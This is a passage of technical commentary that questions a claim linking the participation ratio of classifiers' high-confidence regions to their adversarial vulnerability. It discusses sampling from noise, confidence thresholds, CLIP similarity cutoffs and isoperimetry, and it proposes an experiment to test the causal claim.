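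The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a sample spreads over the available directions. A sample with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in the remaining 3,062 varies in every direction, but its participation ratio is only about 17. A low ratio therefore does not prove that the underlying set has a low dimension or a small volume.

How the samples are drawn also affects the result. Uniform noise has equal variance in every direction, and a million samples of it would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. The ordinary networks' ratios are almost the same, as would be expected if the search barely moves the samples from the initial noise before an ordinary network becomes confident. The two measurements are also not independent, because a search that travels further moves the samples away from uniform noise, which usually lowers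 the ratio.

Natural photographs are an equally special sample. People would also accept as frogs drawings of frogs, frogs in impossible colours and frogs under heavy noise, none of which are in CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs, so most frog photographs are in the network's "frog" region too. Sampling that region by picking photographs would give a participation ratio of about 10 instead of 3,060. The comparison for CLIP has a different problem, because photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple caption, so the threshold of 0.6 excludes the pictures that the caption describes.

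The confidence threshold also complicates the comparison between networks. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test photographs that they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 leaves out most of these photographs. Dividing all of a network's scores by 2 would shrink its high-confidence regions further without changing its answers or adversarial examples. Part of the relationship between robustness and the participation ratio may therefore come from differences in confidence.

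These objections concern the claim that the difference in dimension is exponential and that it causes adversarial examples. They do not affect the finding that ordinary networks confidently assign a class to noise that has been changed very slightly. People plainly do not do this, so the networks are excessively invariant.

The evidence for a causal link is a correlation and a simplified model. Adversarial training could lower the participation ratio and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. The model also shows that high dimension alone is not enough, because the region must also be large. An ellipsoid of full dimension with radii of 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468 from a random point, hardly closer than one of very low dimension.

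The argument would be more convincing if it used volume. If one class's region filled a tenth of pixel space, isoperimetry would guarantee that at least 99.9% of random points lay within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74 of it, the limit under the usual budget. This would hold for any shape of region and any number of pixels. But the participation ratio does not measure volume, and photographs make up such a tiny part of pixel space that they could all lie farther away.

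Training networks to have smaller high-confidence regions, without using any adversarial images, could test the causal claim more directly. If the claim is right, the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack should rise.
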